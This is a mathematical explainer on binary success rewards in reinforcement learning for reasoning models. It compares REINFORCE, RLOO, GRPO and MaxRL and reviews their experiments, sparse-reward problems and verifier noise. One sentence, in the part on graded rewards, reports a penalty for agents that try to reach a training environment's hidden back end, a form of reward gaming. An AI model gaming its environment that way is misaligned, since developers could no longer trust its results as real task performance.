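Binary rewards can fairly be called the default for reasoning models trained on mathematics and code. Damani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all successful applications of reinforcement learning to reasoning used binary correctness rewards. Gupta and Joshi write that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) underpins most open reasoning models, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the weaker claim that developers often use it.

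Technical reports from 2026 give more detail, but only about developers that release their models' weights. *GLM-5* describes "binary outcome rewards" for mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. Judge models decide some of these rewards, so not all of them are strictly verifiable. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a solution to a competitive programming problem earns 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise, while a language model checks the mathematics answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls RLVR its primary training stage and follows it with separate stages for long software tasks and human preferences.

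But these rewards no longer account for all the training, even in mathematics and code. Z.ai finished training GLM-5 with on-policy distillation, and DeepSeek and Nvidia each used it to combine their specialist models into one.

Some checkable tasks also suit graded rewards better. Nvidia gives a continuous reward for tracking objects in video, based partly on how accurately the model locates them. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) rewards tool use by the share of required criteria an attempt meets, with deductions for forbidden content. Trying to reach the environment's hidden back end earns −0.25.

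Binary rewards are only partly the default in navigation. Some systems rely mainly on a reward for success, but many others also reward getting closer to the goal, as a later section describes.

No explicit rule can decide whether a piece of open-ended writing is good. *DeepSeek-V4* uses a model to judge answers against written criteria. *GLM-5* combines rules with two kinds of learned reward model, and adds responses by human experts because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose. Office work is also hard to judge by rule, because a spreadsheet or report has to follow unstated professional conventions as well as reach the right conclusion. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* therefore leaves judging its quality to a human evaluator or a model standing in for one.

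## What training on success and failure optimises

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is the pass rate p, so ordinary reinforcement learning optimises pass@1, averaged over the training tasks. But some widely used algorithms rescale the reward to favour some tasks over others, so they optimise a different objective.

### Getting a gradient from fixed verdicts

Because the reward of a finished attempt is fixed, the gradient has to come from the probability of the attempt. Write π(z) for the probability that the policy produces attempt z, and r(z) for the reward of that attempt. The pass rate is a sum over all possible attempts:

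p = Σ π(z) r(z).

Its gradient, ∇p, lists how fast p changes as each parameter of the model changes. The rewards are constants, so

∇p = Σ r(z) ∇π(z).

This sum isn't yet an average that sampling could estimate. The log-derivative step turns it into one. The usual rule for differentiating a logarithm says that ∇log π(z) = ∇π(z) / π(z). Substituting π(z) ∇log π(z) for ∇π(z) gives

∇p = Σ π(z) r(z) ∇log π(z).

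Every term now contains the factor π(z), so the sum is the average of r(z) ∇log π(z) over attempts sampled from the policy. With G attempts, the estimate is

∇p ≈ (r_1 S_1 + r_2 S_2 + … + r_G S_G) / G, where S_i = ∇log π(z_i).

This is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992.

A language model can compute S_i exactly, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Supervised learning differentiates the same sum when it has a target text. REINFORCE in effect treats each successful attempt as a target to copy and ignores the failures. It gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, including tokens that didn't help.

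To check the formula, suppose a policy with a single parameter θ chooses between two routes and takes the correct one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Then S is 1 − p for the correct route and −p for the wrong one. The average of r × S is p(1 − p), which is the derivative of p, so the formula holds here. That derivative is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p = 0.01, so the gradient is small for a policy that rarely succeeds, even when it is estimated without error.

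### Baselines, and a group of eight

The average of S over all attempts is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. An algorithm can therefore subtract a fixed number, called a baseline, from every reward without changing the average gradient. This reduces noise. If p = 0.9, plain REINFORCE pushes up nine attempts in ten by the full amount and relies on those pushes largely cancelling out over many samples. With a baseline of 0.9, successes count for 0.1 and failures for −0.9. The reward minus the baseline is called the attempt's advantage.

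RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, uses the average reward of the other attempts in the group as the baseline:

A_i = r_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1).

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a maze and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven attempts, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each failure has 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. GRPO subtracts the mean of all eight rewards, 0.25, and divides by their standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73 and each failure has −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. Under both methods the advantages add up to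 zero, so the total negative weight on the six failures is as large as the total positive weight on the two successes.

RLOO leaves each attempt's own reward out of its baseline so that the baseline is independent of that attempt. Subtracting the whole group's mean instead would give 0.75 and −0.25, which are 7/8 of RLOO's values, so the update would have the same direction but be slightly smaller.

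Within this group, GRPO's advantages are also RLOO's multiplied by a single factor, about 2.0. But the factor varies between groups, from 2.6 when one attempt in eight succeeds to 1.75 when four do. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight than RLOO to tasks that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

### The logarithm of the pass rate

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes maximising log p instead of p, in line with supervised learning. By the logarithm rule again,

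∇log p = ∇p / p.

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this gives 100 times the weight to a task with a pass rate of 0.01, and twice the weight to one with a pass rate of 0.5.

A standard series shows how the two objectives are related:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …] = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k.

If p = 0.1, log p is −2.30. The first term alone gives −0.90, and the first 16 terms give −2.23.

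The gradient of the kth term is (1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p. Since pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k has the gradient k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p, each term supplies 1/k of the gradient of pass@k:

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2) ∇pass@2 + (1/3) ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, so Tajwar and colleagues call it a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. The first term supplies 99% of the likelihood gradient at p = 0.99 but only 1% at p = 0.01, so the approximation is good for easy tasks and very poor for hard ones. Their method, MaxRL, keeps the first T terms.

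### Why dividing by the successes changes the goal

If K of the G attempts succeed, REINFORCE adds up S over the successes and divides by G. MaxRL divides the same sum by K, which avoids the cumbersome work of estimating each pass@k gradient separately.

The successes are random draws from all the successful attempts the policy could produce. The average of S over all those possible successes is Σ π(z) r(z) S(z) divided by p, or ∇p / p, which is the gradient of log p. The average of S over the sampled successes therefore estimates the likelihood gradient, which is the first of the method's two theorems. Dividing the sum of S over the successes by G instead of K multiplies that average by K/G, the group's success rate. On average, this restores the factor p and gives ∇p.

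There is a catch, because a group may contain no successes, and then MaxRL makes no update for that task. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, so the average update is

∇log p × [1 − (1 − p)^G].

This equals exactly the first G terms of the series, by the second theorem. For example, with p = 0.1 and eight attempts, the task's weight is 5.7, compared with 10 under full maximum likelihood and 1 under ordinary reinforcement learning.

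In REINFORCE, sampling more attempts per task makes the estimate of ∇p less noisy but doesn't change the objective. In MaxRL, it also brings the objective closer to log p. A developer could get the full likelihood gradient by sampling each task until an attempt succeeds, but at p = 0.01 that would take 100 attempts on average.

The practical version also subtracts the average of S over the whole group to reduce noise, which gives the advantage

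A_i = (r_i − mean) / mean.

The only change from GRPO is dividing by the mean instead of the standard deviation. Because the code skips groups without successes, the baseline slightly changes the objective, to the first G − 1 terms. The table gives the advantage of each success, then of each failure, in a group of eight.

| Successes in the group | RLOO | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, −0.14 | 2.65, −0.38 | 7.00, −1.00 |
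| 2 | 0.86, −0.29 | 1.73, −0.58 | 3.00, −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.57, −0.57 | 1.00, −1.00 | 1.00, −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.14, −1.00 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.14, −1.00 |

If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero under all three methods. With groups of two attempts, the methods are identical, because only a group with one success and one failure has nonzero advantages, and all three methods give the success 1 and the failure −1.

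### How much each task counts

Each method's average gradient has the form w(p) ∇p, where w(p) is the weight that a task with pass rate p receives. T is the number of terms that MaxRL keeps.

| Method | Weight w(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, including RLOO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p | 14.9 | 2 | 1.01 |
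| MaxRL, T = 128 | (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p | 72.4 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

GRPO's weight rises as much for tasks that the policy almost always solves as for tasks it rarely solves. Tajwar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this could explain part of the fall in pass@k that often follows GRPO training, if the training data contain many easy tasks.

The GRPO row also assumes a group large enough to estimate the standard deviation accurately. At p = 0.01, most groups of 16 have no successes, and the weight averages about 3.7. Practical MaxRL with 16 attempts has a weight of 14.0, so the gap between the two methods is wider than in the table.

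A large weight does not always mean a large update, because ∇p is small when p is close to 0 or 1. For the policy with two routes, multiplying w(p) by p(1 − p) gives √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO, which is largest at p = 0.5, and 1 − p for maximum likelihood, which is largest for the hardest tasks. In measurements on an image classifier, GRPO's gradients were likewise largest for images with pass rates near 0.5, while those of MaxRL and maximum likelihood were largest near 0.

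Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) also found, in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, that changing the advantages can amount to changing the goal. They worked backwards from versions of GRPO modified to raise pass@k and found that these algorithms implicitly optimise substitute rewards.

### Four experiments

Tajwar and colleagues tested MaxRL on four kinds of task, always updating the model once per batch of fresh attempts. Their comparisons therefore don't cover the common practice of reusing attempts for several updates.

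The first experiment was classifying ImageNet photographs, where the exact likelihood gradient is available for comparison. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained from scratch for 20 passes over the data and received a reward of 1 for sampling the right label. With 1,024 or more attempts per image, MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training. GRPO improved with more attempts but still did worse, and REINFORCE barely learned.

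MaxRL needs many attempts because, when the pass rate is low, a small T gives it a much smaller weight than maximum likelihood. An untrained network gives the right label a probability of about 0.001. At that pass rate, maximum likelihood has a weight of 1,000, while MaxRL has a weight of about 641 with T = 1,024 and only about 16 with T = 16.

REINFORCE fails here partly because its steps are too small. At the start, all the images have similar pass rates, so its gradient is roughly the likelihood gradient divided by 1,000. Tajwar and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for every method and tried values up to 1.0. REINFORCE would have needed a rate of about 100 to match the first steps of likelihood training, but that would also have magnified the sampling noise. The researchers note that the failure may be due to training from scratch, since REINFORCE does produce usable gradients on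 pretrained models.

The maze experiment comes closer to ordinary practice. The model trained on one million different mazes and was then tested on 256 new ones. RLOO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4 on every pass@k measured, including pass@1. GRPO with 128 attempts did worse than MaxRL with 16. After training with GRPO or RLOO, pass@k was barely higher than pass@1, so the model kept failing the same mazes however often it tried.

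A lower-compute version, with 32 mazes per step instead of 256 but 20,000 steps instead of 9,000, allowed comparison with more methods. These included PKPO, which optimises pass@k directly, here with k = 16, and SELF, which concentrates training on problems with low success rates. SELF reached 87.5% on pass@256 but only 46.1% on pass@1.

The third experiment trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a language model with 360 million parameters, on a small, fixed set of problems: the GSM8K training set of school mathematics. Training made 50 passes through the set, with 128 attempts per problem in each pass. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at the end. The table gives the results for GSM8K and for the maze runs that used less compute.

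| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | not reported | not reported | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

On GSM8K the gain in pass@1 is modest, and most of the difference appears only with many attempts. GRPO and RLOO pushed the pass rates on individual training problems towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them broadly spread. MaxRL also beat PKPO on pass@16, even though PKPO was optimising pass@16. Within a limited training run, optimising a metric can therefore raise it less than optimising a different objective does.

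In their largest experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained two pretrained models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 1,000 training steps used 256 problems, with 16 attempts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1, and GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k. MaxRL also raised pass@k above the original model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

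The reduction in samples assumes a perfect verifier to pick out the correct attempt. Without one, a user might take the most common answer. When scored on that answer, the 4-billion-parameter model still did better after MaxRL than after GRPO, but often only slightly. With thousands of samples per question, it scored 74.0% after MaxRL and 72.4% after GRPO on MATH-500, and 14.0% after MaxRL and 7.0% after GRPO on the harder BeyondAIME.

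Some evidence that MaxRL taught this model to solve entirely new problems is weaker than it looks. With 4,096 attempts per question on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the MaxRL model solved 27 at least once, while the original and GRPO models each solved 23. Three questions were solved only by the MaxRL model, with 15 correct attempts among 12,288. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce about 12 correct answers in that many attempts. Tajwar and colleagues found that the other two models assigned low probabilities to the texts of these 15 attempts, but this does not show that the reasoning was sound.

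There is little independent evidence on MaxRL, and it is mixed. *ANCORA* (2026), which presents a self-play method for training reasoning models, uses the MaxRL advantage. In early exploratory runs, changing the normalisation made no large or consistent difference to final performance. These runs were not a controlled comparison, so they don't refute the original results, but they suggest that the gain from MaxRL may depend on the task and the training set-up.

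### If average success is what counts

A user who gets one answer per question and cannot check it presumably wants the highest average pass rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning already maximises that rate, so the case for maximising likelihood instead is not obvious.

If a policy could learn to solve every task every time, the two objectives would have the same best policy. Their best policies differ when getting better at some tasks means getting worse at others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) studies this with a simple model in which the policy chooses among a fixed set of strategies and uses the same mix for every task.

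Suppose seven of ten mathematics problems can be solved only by algebra and three only by trying out cases, and each strategy always works on the problems it can solve. If the policy uses algebra with probability a on every problem and otherwise tries out cases, its average pass rate is 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a). This is highest at a = 1, where the policy always solves the seven algebra problems and never solves the other three. The average logarithm of the pass rate is highest at a = 0.7.

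| Objective | Best a | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Average logarithm of the pass rate | 0.7 | 58% | 98% |

The likelihood objective lowers the chance of success by 12 percentage points for a user with one attempt, but raises it by 28 for a user with eight attempts and a reliable checker. GRPO also ends up at a = 1, because the two groups of problems have pass rates of a and 1 − a, and its symmetrical weight is the same for both. The seven algebra problems therefore always outweigh the other three. Real training is much less tidy, but GRPO and RLOO did push GSM8K pass rates towards 0 and 1.

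Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some of the tasks, every change that raises average pass@1 must lower the pass rate on at least one task. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every task, the policy can raise the average without lowering any task's pass rate by using that strategy more. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but the theorem doesn't establish that for real models. It holds each strategy's success rate fixed, whereas training might raise that rate, for example by making the model better at algebra.

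The same conflict can arise within a single update, as *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains. For any one task, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction. Across many tasks, however, the pass@k gradient favours hard tasks, because it weights each task by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the probability of solving that task in one attempt. Because all tasks share the model's parameters, an update that helps the hard ones may harm the rest. If the harm is large enough, pass@k rises while average pass@1 falls.

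In the algebra example, suppose a is 0.9, so average pass@1 is 66%. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds 0.7 for the algebra problems and −0.3 for the others, which gives 0.4, so it raises a. Maximum likelihood first divides each term by its pass rate, which gives 0.7/0.9 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.2, so its next update lowers a and makes average pass@1 worse. Barakat and colleagues analyse pass@k training, but their argument also applies to MaxRL because it too gives more weight to hard tasks.

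The experiments above seem to contradict this, because MaxRL usually had the higher pass@1 in the end. This is probably because the average pass rate provides little training signal on hard tasks, so training on it can stall long before reaching the policy that maximises it. Maximising likelihood may therefore work better even for someone who cares only about average success, though this depends on how long training lasts. On GSM8K, a developer who stopped after 10 passes would have had a better pass@1 with GRPO or RLOO.

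Maximum likelihood is also only one point on a scale of weights of the form p^−γ (Zheng, 2026), where γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and higher values favour hard tasks even more. *RL2ML* shows mathematically that the best γ depends on the measure of success, how strongly each task responds to training, and how noisy the gradient estimates are. Comparisons should also use updates of equal length, because otherwise a method may do better only by taking larger steps.

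Tajwar and colleagues tested one intermediate point, γ = 1/2. MaxRL matched or beat it on all four mathematics benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter model, and clearly beat it on mazes and GSM8K. These results support weighting hard tasks heavily in these settings, but they don't show that γ = 1 is best.

### Rare successes and wrong verdicts

Giving rare successes a heavy weight is risky if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong attempts. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are wrong, but the verifier accepts one. In the table for groups of eight, that attempt gets an advantage of 1.00 under RLOO, 2.65 under GRPO and 7.00 under MaxRL. The risk is greatest on the hardest tasks, where genuine successes are fewest.

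*MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Budianu and Bejar, tested how wrong verdicts affect training. Countdown asks a model to reach a target number by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic. Budianu and Bejar trained a half-billion-parameter model for 50 steps, flipping each verdict with a probability of 10%, and then evaluated it with correct verdicts. Pass@1 was 51.3% without flips and 29.8% with them, while pass@32 fell only from 78.0% to 74.0%. The model trained with flips could still solve most problems within 32 attempts, but it was much less likely to succeed on a single attempt.

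These are single runs, and random flips are a crude approximation of real verifiers' mistakes. When 10% of verdicts are flipped, a group of 16 wrong attempts has an 81% chance of containing at least one false success. Budianu and Bejar also replayed recorded attempts to measure how much of MaxRL's weight would go to false successes. The share was 4.5% with 1% of verdicts flipped and 30.8% with 10% flipped.

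They did not train the language model with RLOO under the same noise, so the Countdown result alone doesn't show that MaxRL is more fragile than RLOO. They compared the two methods on a toy problem with 48 tasks and 12 possible actions. When the share of flipped verdicts rose from zero to 20%, RLOO's pass@1 fell from 89.1% to 69.6%, and MaxRL's fell from 66.5% to 25.3%. MaxRL was well behind even with perfect verdicts, so here too, optimising the average directly gave the better average.

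Two remedies reduced the damage. The first gave less weight early in training to groups with few successes. This raised Countdown pass@1 under 10% noise from 29.8% to 41.9%, but it weakens MaxRL's intended emphasis on hard tasks. The second counted an attempt as a success only if both the verifier and a language model judge accepted it. The judge wrongly accepted about a quarter of incorrect answers, but in the replayed attempts it still cut the weight on false successes from 30.8% to 12.4%. Adding a judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the verifier's.

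## Why learning stalls when correct attempts are rare

Giving rare successes extra weight helps only if the policy sometimes succeeds. When every attempt at a task fails, RLOO, GRPO and MaxRL learn nothing from it. Writers often call this sparsity, but they also use the word for two other problems. One is credit assignment, the difficulty of telling which steps in a long attempt helped when the only feedback is a single result. The other is that a binary reward contains little information, especially when attempts almost always fail.

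These problems can occur separately. If a policy solves a task half the time, nearly every group of attempts contains both successes and failures, and each reward is as informative as a binary reward can be. But if each attempt is thousands of tokens long, it is still hard to tell which tokens determined whether it succeeded.

### Groups that teach nothing

A group teaches nothing when all its attempts get the same reward. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a wasted group is

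p^G + (1 − p)^G.

When training compares rewards within a group of attempts, a group gives no learning signal if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this happens in 43% of groups when each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1) and each group has eight attempts (G = 8). In nearly all of these groups, every attempt fails. With a 1% chance of success and 16 attempts per group, the figure is 85%.

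| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 88% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a policy with a pass rate of 0.9 also wastes 43% of its groups of eight. This matters less because the policy has little left to learn on such a task. Larger groups help, but they require many attempts when the pass rate is low. At a pass rate of 0.01, a group needs 69 attempts for an even chance of containing a success and 299 for a 95% chance.

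Pass rates vary between tasks and change during training, so an average pass rate can hide how many groups give no learning signal. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters on 200 problems from MBPP, a set of Python exercises, using groups of four programs. Over the whole run, 83% of the programs earned zero and 74% of the groups gave no learning signal. If every problem had had a constant pass rate of 17%, only about 47% of groups would have given no signal.

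Most of the wasted groups must have been complete failures. The other 26% of groups each contained at least one success in four attempts, which accounts for at least 6.5 percentage points of the 17% success rate. The remaining successes could fill at most about 10% of the groups, so at least 63% of all groups failed completely.

The model received almost no reward for about 600 steps, but the run still recovered and eventually reached roughly 40% accuracy on its training problems. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, progress on one can raise the pass rate on another whose own groups of attempts have provided no learning signal.

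Bansal and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained a model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find passages containing the answer. Under a binary reward, all eight rewrites scored zero in 18.34% of groups, but the rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups. If both figures describe the same groups, all eight rewrites succeeded in about three-quarters of them, so most of the groups that gave no learning signal came from easy questions. A graded reward, which gives partial credit, differed within 44% of groups. In the rest, all eight rewrites still received the same score, perhaps because many were nearly identical.

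Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. The model had already learned from videos of correct solutions. Over 1,000 steps of training that rewarded only success, its success rate on mazes rose steadily from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, which involves joining pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't cross, its success rate started at 2.4% and stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% at every measurement.

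Zhu and colleagues argue that learning stalled on FlowFree because successes within groups were rare. That is plausible, but the average pass rate of 2.4% doesn't establish it alone. If every puzzle had that pass rate, about 32% of groups of 16, the study's usual size, would contain at least one success. Either the successes were concentrated in a few easy puzzles, or the policy learned little from its successes. A reward with partial credit raised the success rate on FlowFree to 7.9%.

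### One verdict for many steps

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose an attempt at the sum of primes lists all eight primes correctly but adds them up wrongly. Its negative advantage makes both the correct list and the faulty addition less likely.

Such mistakes average out over many attempts, because a useful step appears more often in successes than in failures. The number of attempts needed depends on how much the step changes the success rate. Suppose attempts succeed 60% of the time with a certain step and 40% without it. With 50 attempts of each kind, the expected difference is about twice its standard error, so it is just detectable. If the step changes the success rate by only 2 percentage points, detecting the difference equally reliably takes about 5,000 attempts of each kind. In a text of several thousand tokens, most choices probably change the success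 rate by even less.

The problem is severe for agents that use software tools over several turns. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) measures the fraction of steps toward a result that a verifier can judge separately. This fraction is typically about 0.15 for agents that receive one final verdict. The highest it reports for multi-turn tool use is about 0.4, on BFCL V3, a test with a check after each turn.

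Even that check detects only turns that change something. An agent booking a train may first have to look up the timetable, but the lookup changes nothing in the booking system. A program that inspects the bookings therefore can't detect whether the lookup helped, unless someone has specified in advance which lookups are needed.

### Less than one bit per attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely, the average information is lower. For a task with pass rate p, it is

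H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a binary reward provides on average 1 bit of information per attempt at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. A success at p = 0.01 provides 6.6 bits because it is surprising, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Each failure provides about 0.014 bits because it was almost certain.

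A group of 16 attempts at this pass rate therefore yields at most 1.3 bits of information on average, even if the attempts contain tens of thousands of tokens. In a mathematics problem, the text of the attempts adds no outside information about the right answer, because the policy wrote that text. Supervised learning gets far more information from each example, because the target text specifies the right token at every position.

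These figures are upper limits, and an algorithm may use much less information. When all 16 attempts in a group fail, GRPO discards the fact that they were wrong. A more detailed verdict raises the limit. For example, the separate results of three unit tests can provide up to three bits.

### Twenty choices in a row

Suppose a task requires 20 choices, each between two options, and only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible sequences succeeds. A policy that guesses at random and learns only whether the whole sequence was right needs about a million attempts on average to succeed once. If a checker can verify each choice as the policy makes it, 20 checks are enough, because when the checker rejects one option, the other must be right.

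A pretrained model does better than blind guessing, and even a modest advantage on each choice makes a fully correct sequence much more likely. If each choice is right with probability q, independently of the others, a sequence of 20 choices is entirely right with probability q^20.

| Chance of getting each choice right | Pass rate | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
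| 0.7 | 0.08% | 1,253 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 87 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 8 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 3 |

When a task requires 20 independent choices to all be correct, raising the chance of getting each one right from 70% to 90% makes success about 150 times as common. This may help explain why reinforcement learning on outcomes worked poorly with early language models and much better with later ones.

Checking each step is harder than checking the final outcome. A program can immediately detect whether a move in a maze hits a wall, but whether an open corridor leads to the goal depends on the rest of the maze. An ideal check would give the probability that a partial attempt will succeed. As Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, computing this probability is typically intractable, so developers use approximations, whose errors can accumulate over a long attempt.

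### Why the number of checks grows with coverage

Coverage describes how much probability the starting model already gives to correct attempts. Rohatgi and colleagues measure it with a coefficient,

C = the largest value of π*(y) / π(y) over all attempts y,

where π is the starting model and π* is the policy one wants to reach. A large C means poor coverage. If π* is the starting model restricted to its correct attempts, each of those becomes 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p. For blind guessing on the 20 choices, C is 2^20 for the whole sequence, but the same ratio for a single choice is only 2.

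Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that sees only final rewards needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to C. Their proof uses strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely under the starting model. A fraction 10/C of the strings, chosen at random, earns a reward of 1. The target policy strongly favours these strings but stays close enough to the starting model to keep some probability on the rest.

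When C = 1,000, 1% of the strings earn a reward. A method that checks 25 strings has at most a 25% chance of finding a rewarded one. If it finds none, it behaves exactly as it would if no string earned a reward. Rewarding that 1% of strings can therefore change the probability that the method outputs one of them by at most 25 percentage points.

The target policy differs by much more. It gives the rewarded strings a total probability of about 91%, but would give them only 1% if there were no rewards. Even a method that misses by 25 points in each situation would have to change its output by about 40 points between the two. So 25 checks are not enough, and the same reasoning rules out C/40 checks for larger values of C.

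This proof concerns sampling for a single prompt. The method can draw outputs and check them, but it has no other information about the reward and no other tasks to learn from. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a reward with a known structure. In their model, d numerical features of an output determine its reward, and the learner has to find the weight of each feature. They show that the number of reward evaluations can then depend on d instead of on coverage.

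A learner may work out from a few evaluations which kind of output would score well, but it still has to generate one by sampling, so coverage still limits the computation. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Learning from a few evaluations also requires a reward that a few features can describe, which is impossible in the 20-choice task if any of the million sequences might be the right one.

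*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage for a set of tasks as the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that an attempt at a task succeeds and 1/p is the expected number of attempts per success. Hard tasks dominate this average. With one task at p = 0.5 and another at p = 0.01, coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51.

A policy that starts with good coverage may lose it during training. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which REINFORCE makes the best output exponentially rare, even though the average reward keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. Their case needs a graded reward so that the policy can first settle on a second-best output. With a binary reward and only one task, the average reward is p itself, so p can't fall while the average reward rises. With several tasks, p can fall on some of them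 while the average reward rises. In the earlier algebra example, the policy with the highest average pass rate never solved three of the ten problems, so the expected number of attempts needed to solve them was infinite.

### When one label per attempt is enough

A theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It shows that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The learner has a fixed collection of attempts, each labelled with its total reward. It fits a reward for each kind of step so that the rewards in each attempt add up to its total, then treats the fitted rewards as real step labels.

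The theorem assumes that the outcome is a sum of step rewards. In the 20-choice task, a label that counts the right choices satisfies this assumption. Each attempt then gives one equation with 20 unknowns, and a few dozen random attempts will usually determine them all. But if the label is 1 only when all 20 choices are right, a few dozen random attempts will almost certainly all have the label 0.

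Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that when the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, the number of attempts needed grows as H^4/ε², where H is the number of steps and ε is the acceptable shortfall in total reward. The corresponding lower bound with step labels grows as H^3/ε², so using one label per attempt requires about H times as many attempts, or 20 times as many for 20 steps. But if every step has to succeed, the number of attempts can grow as 2^H. For H = 20, their bound shows that a learner needs at least about 262,000 attempts to guarantee an average success rate within one-eighth of the best possible.

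A binary verdict can always be written as a sum over the steps by giving 0 for every step except the last. These step labels contain no more information than the verdict, so, as expected, the two work equally well.

Jia and colleagues also assume that the data covers individual steps well. They compare how often the target policy takes each action in each situation with how often that pair appears in the data. Covering steps can be far less demanding than covering whole attempts, because many routes through a maze pass through the same cell. It helps much less with text if the situation is everything written so far, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each situation, so covering the last step means covering the entire attempt.

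The theorem and the lower bounds are therefore compatible. Outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels when the outcome is a sum of separate contributions and the data cover the important steps. A long proof in which one mistake ruins the result meets neither condition.

### The base-model barrier

The lower bound applies to a single prompt, so training on many tasks might still overcome poor coverage. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study this with a simplified language model that generates N tokens, each from k options. Training changes only the weights of a final layer, which all tasks share. Each prompt has exactly one correct response.

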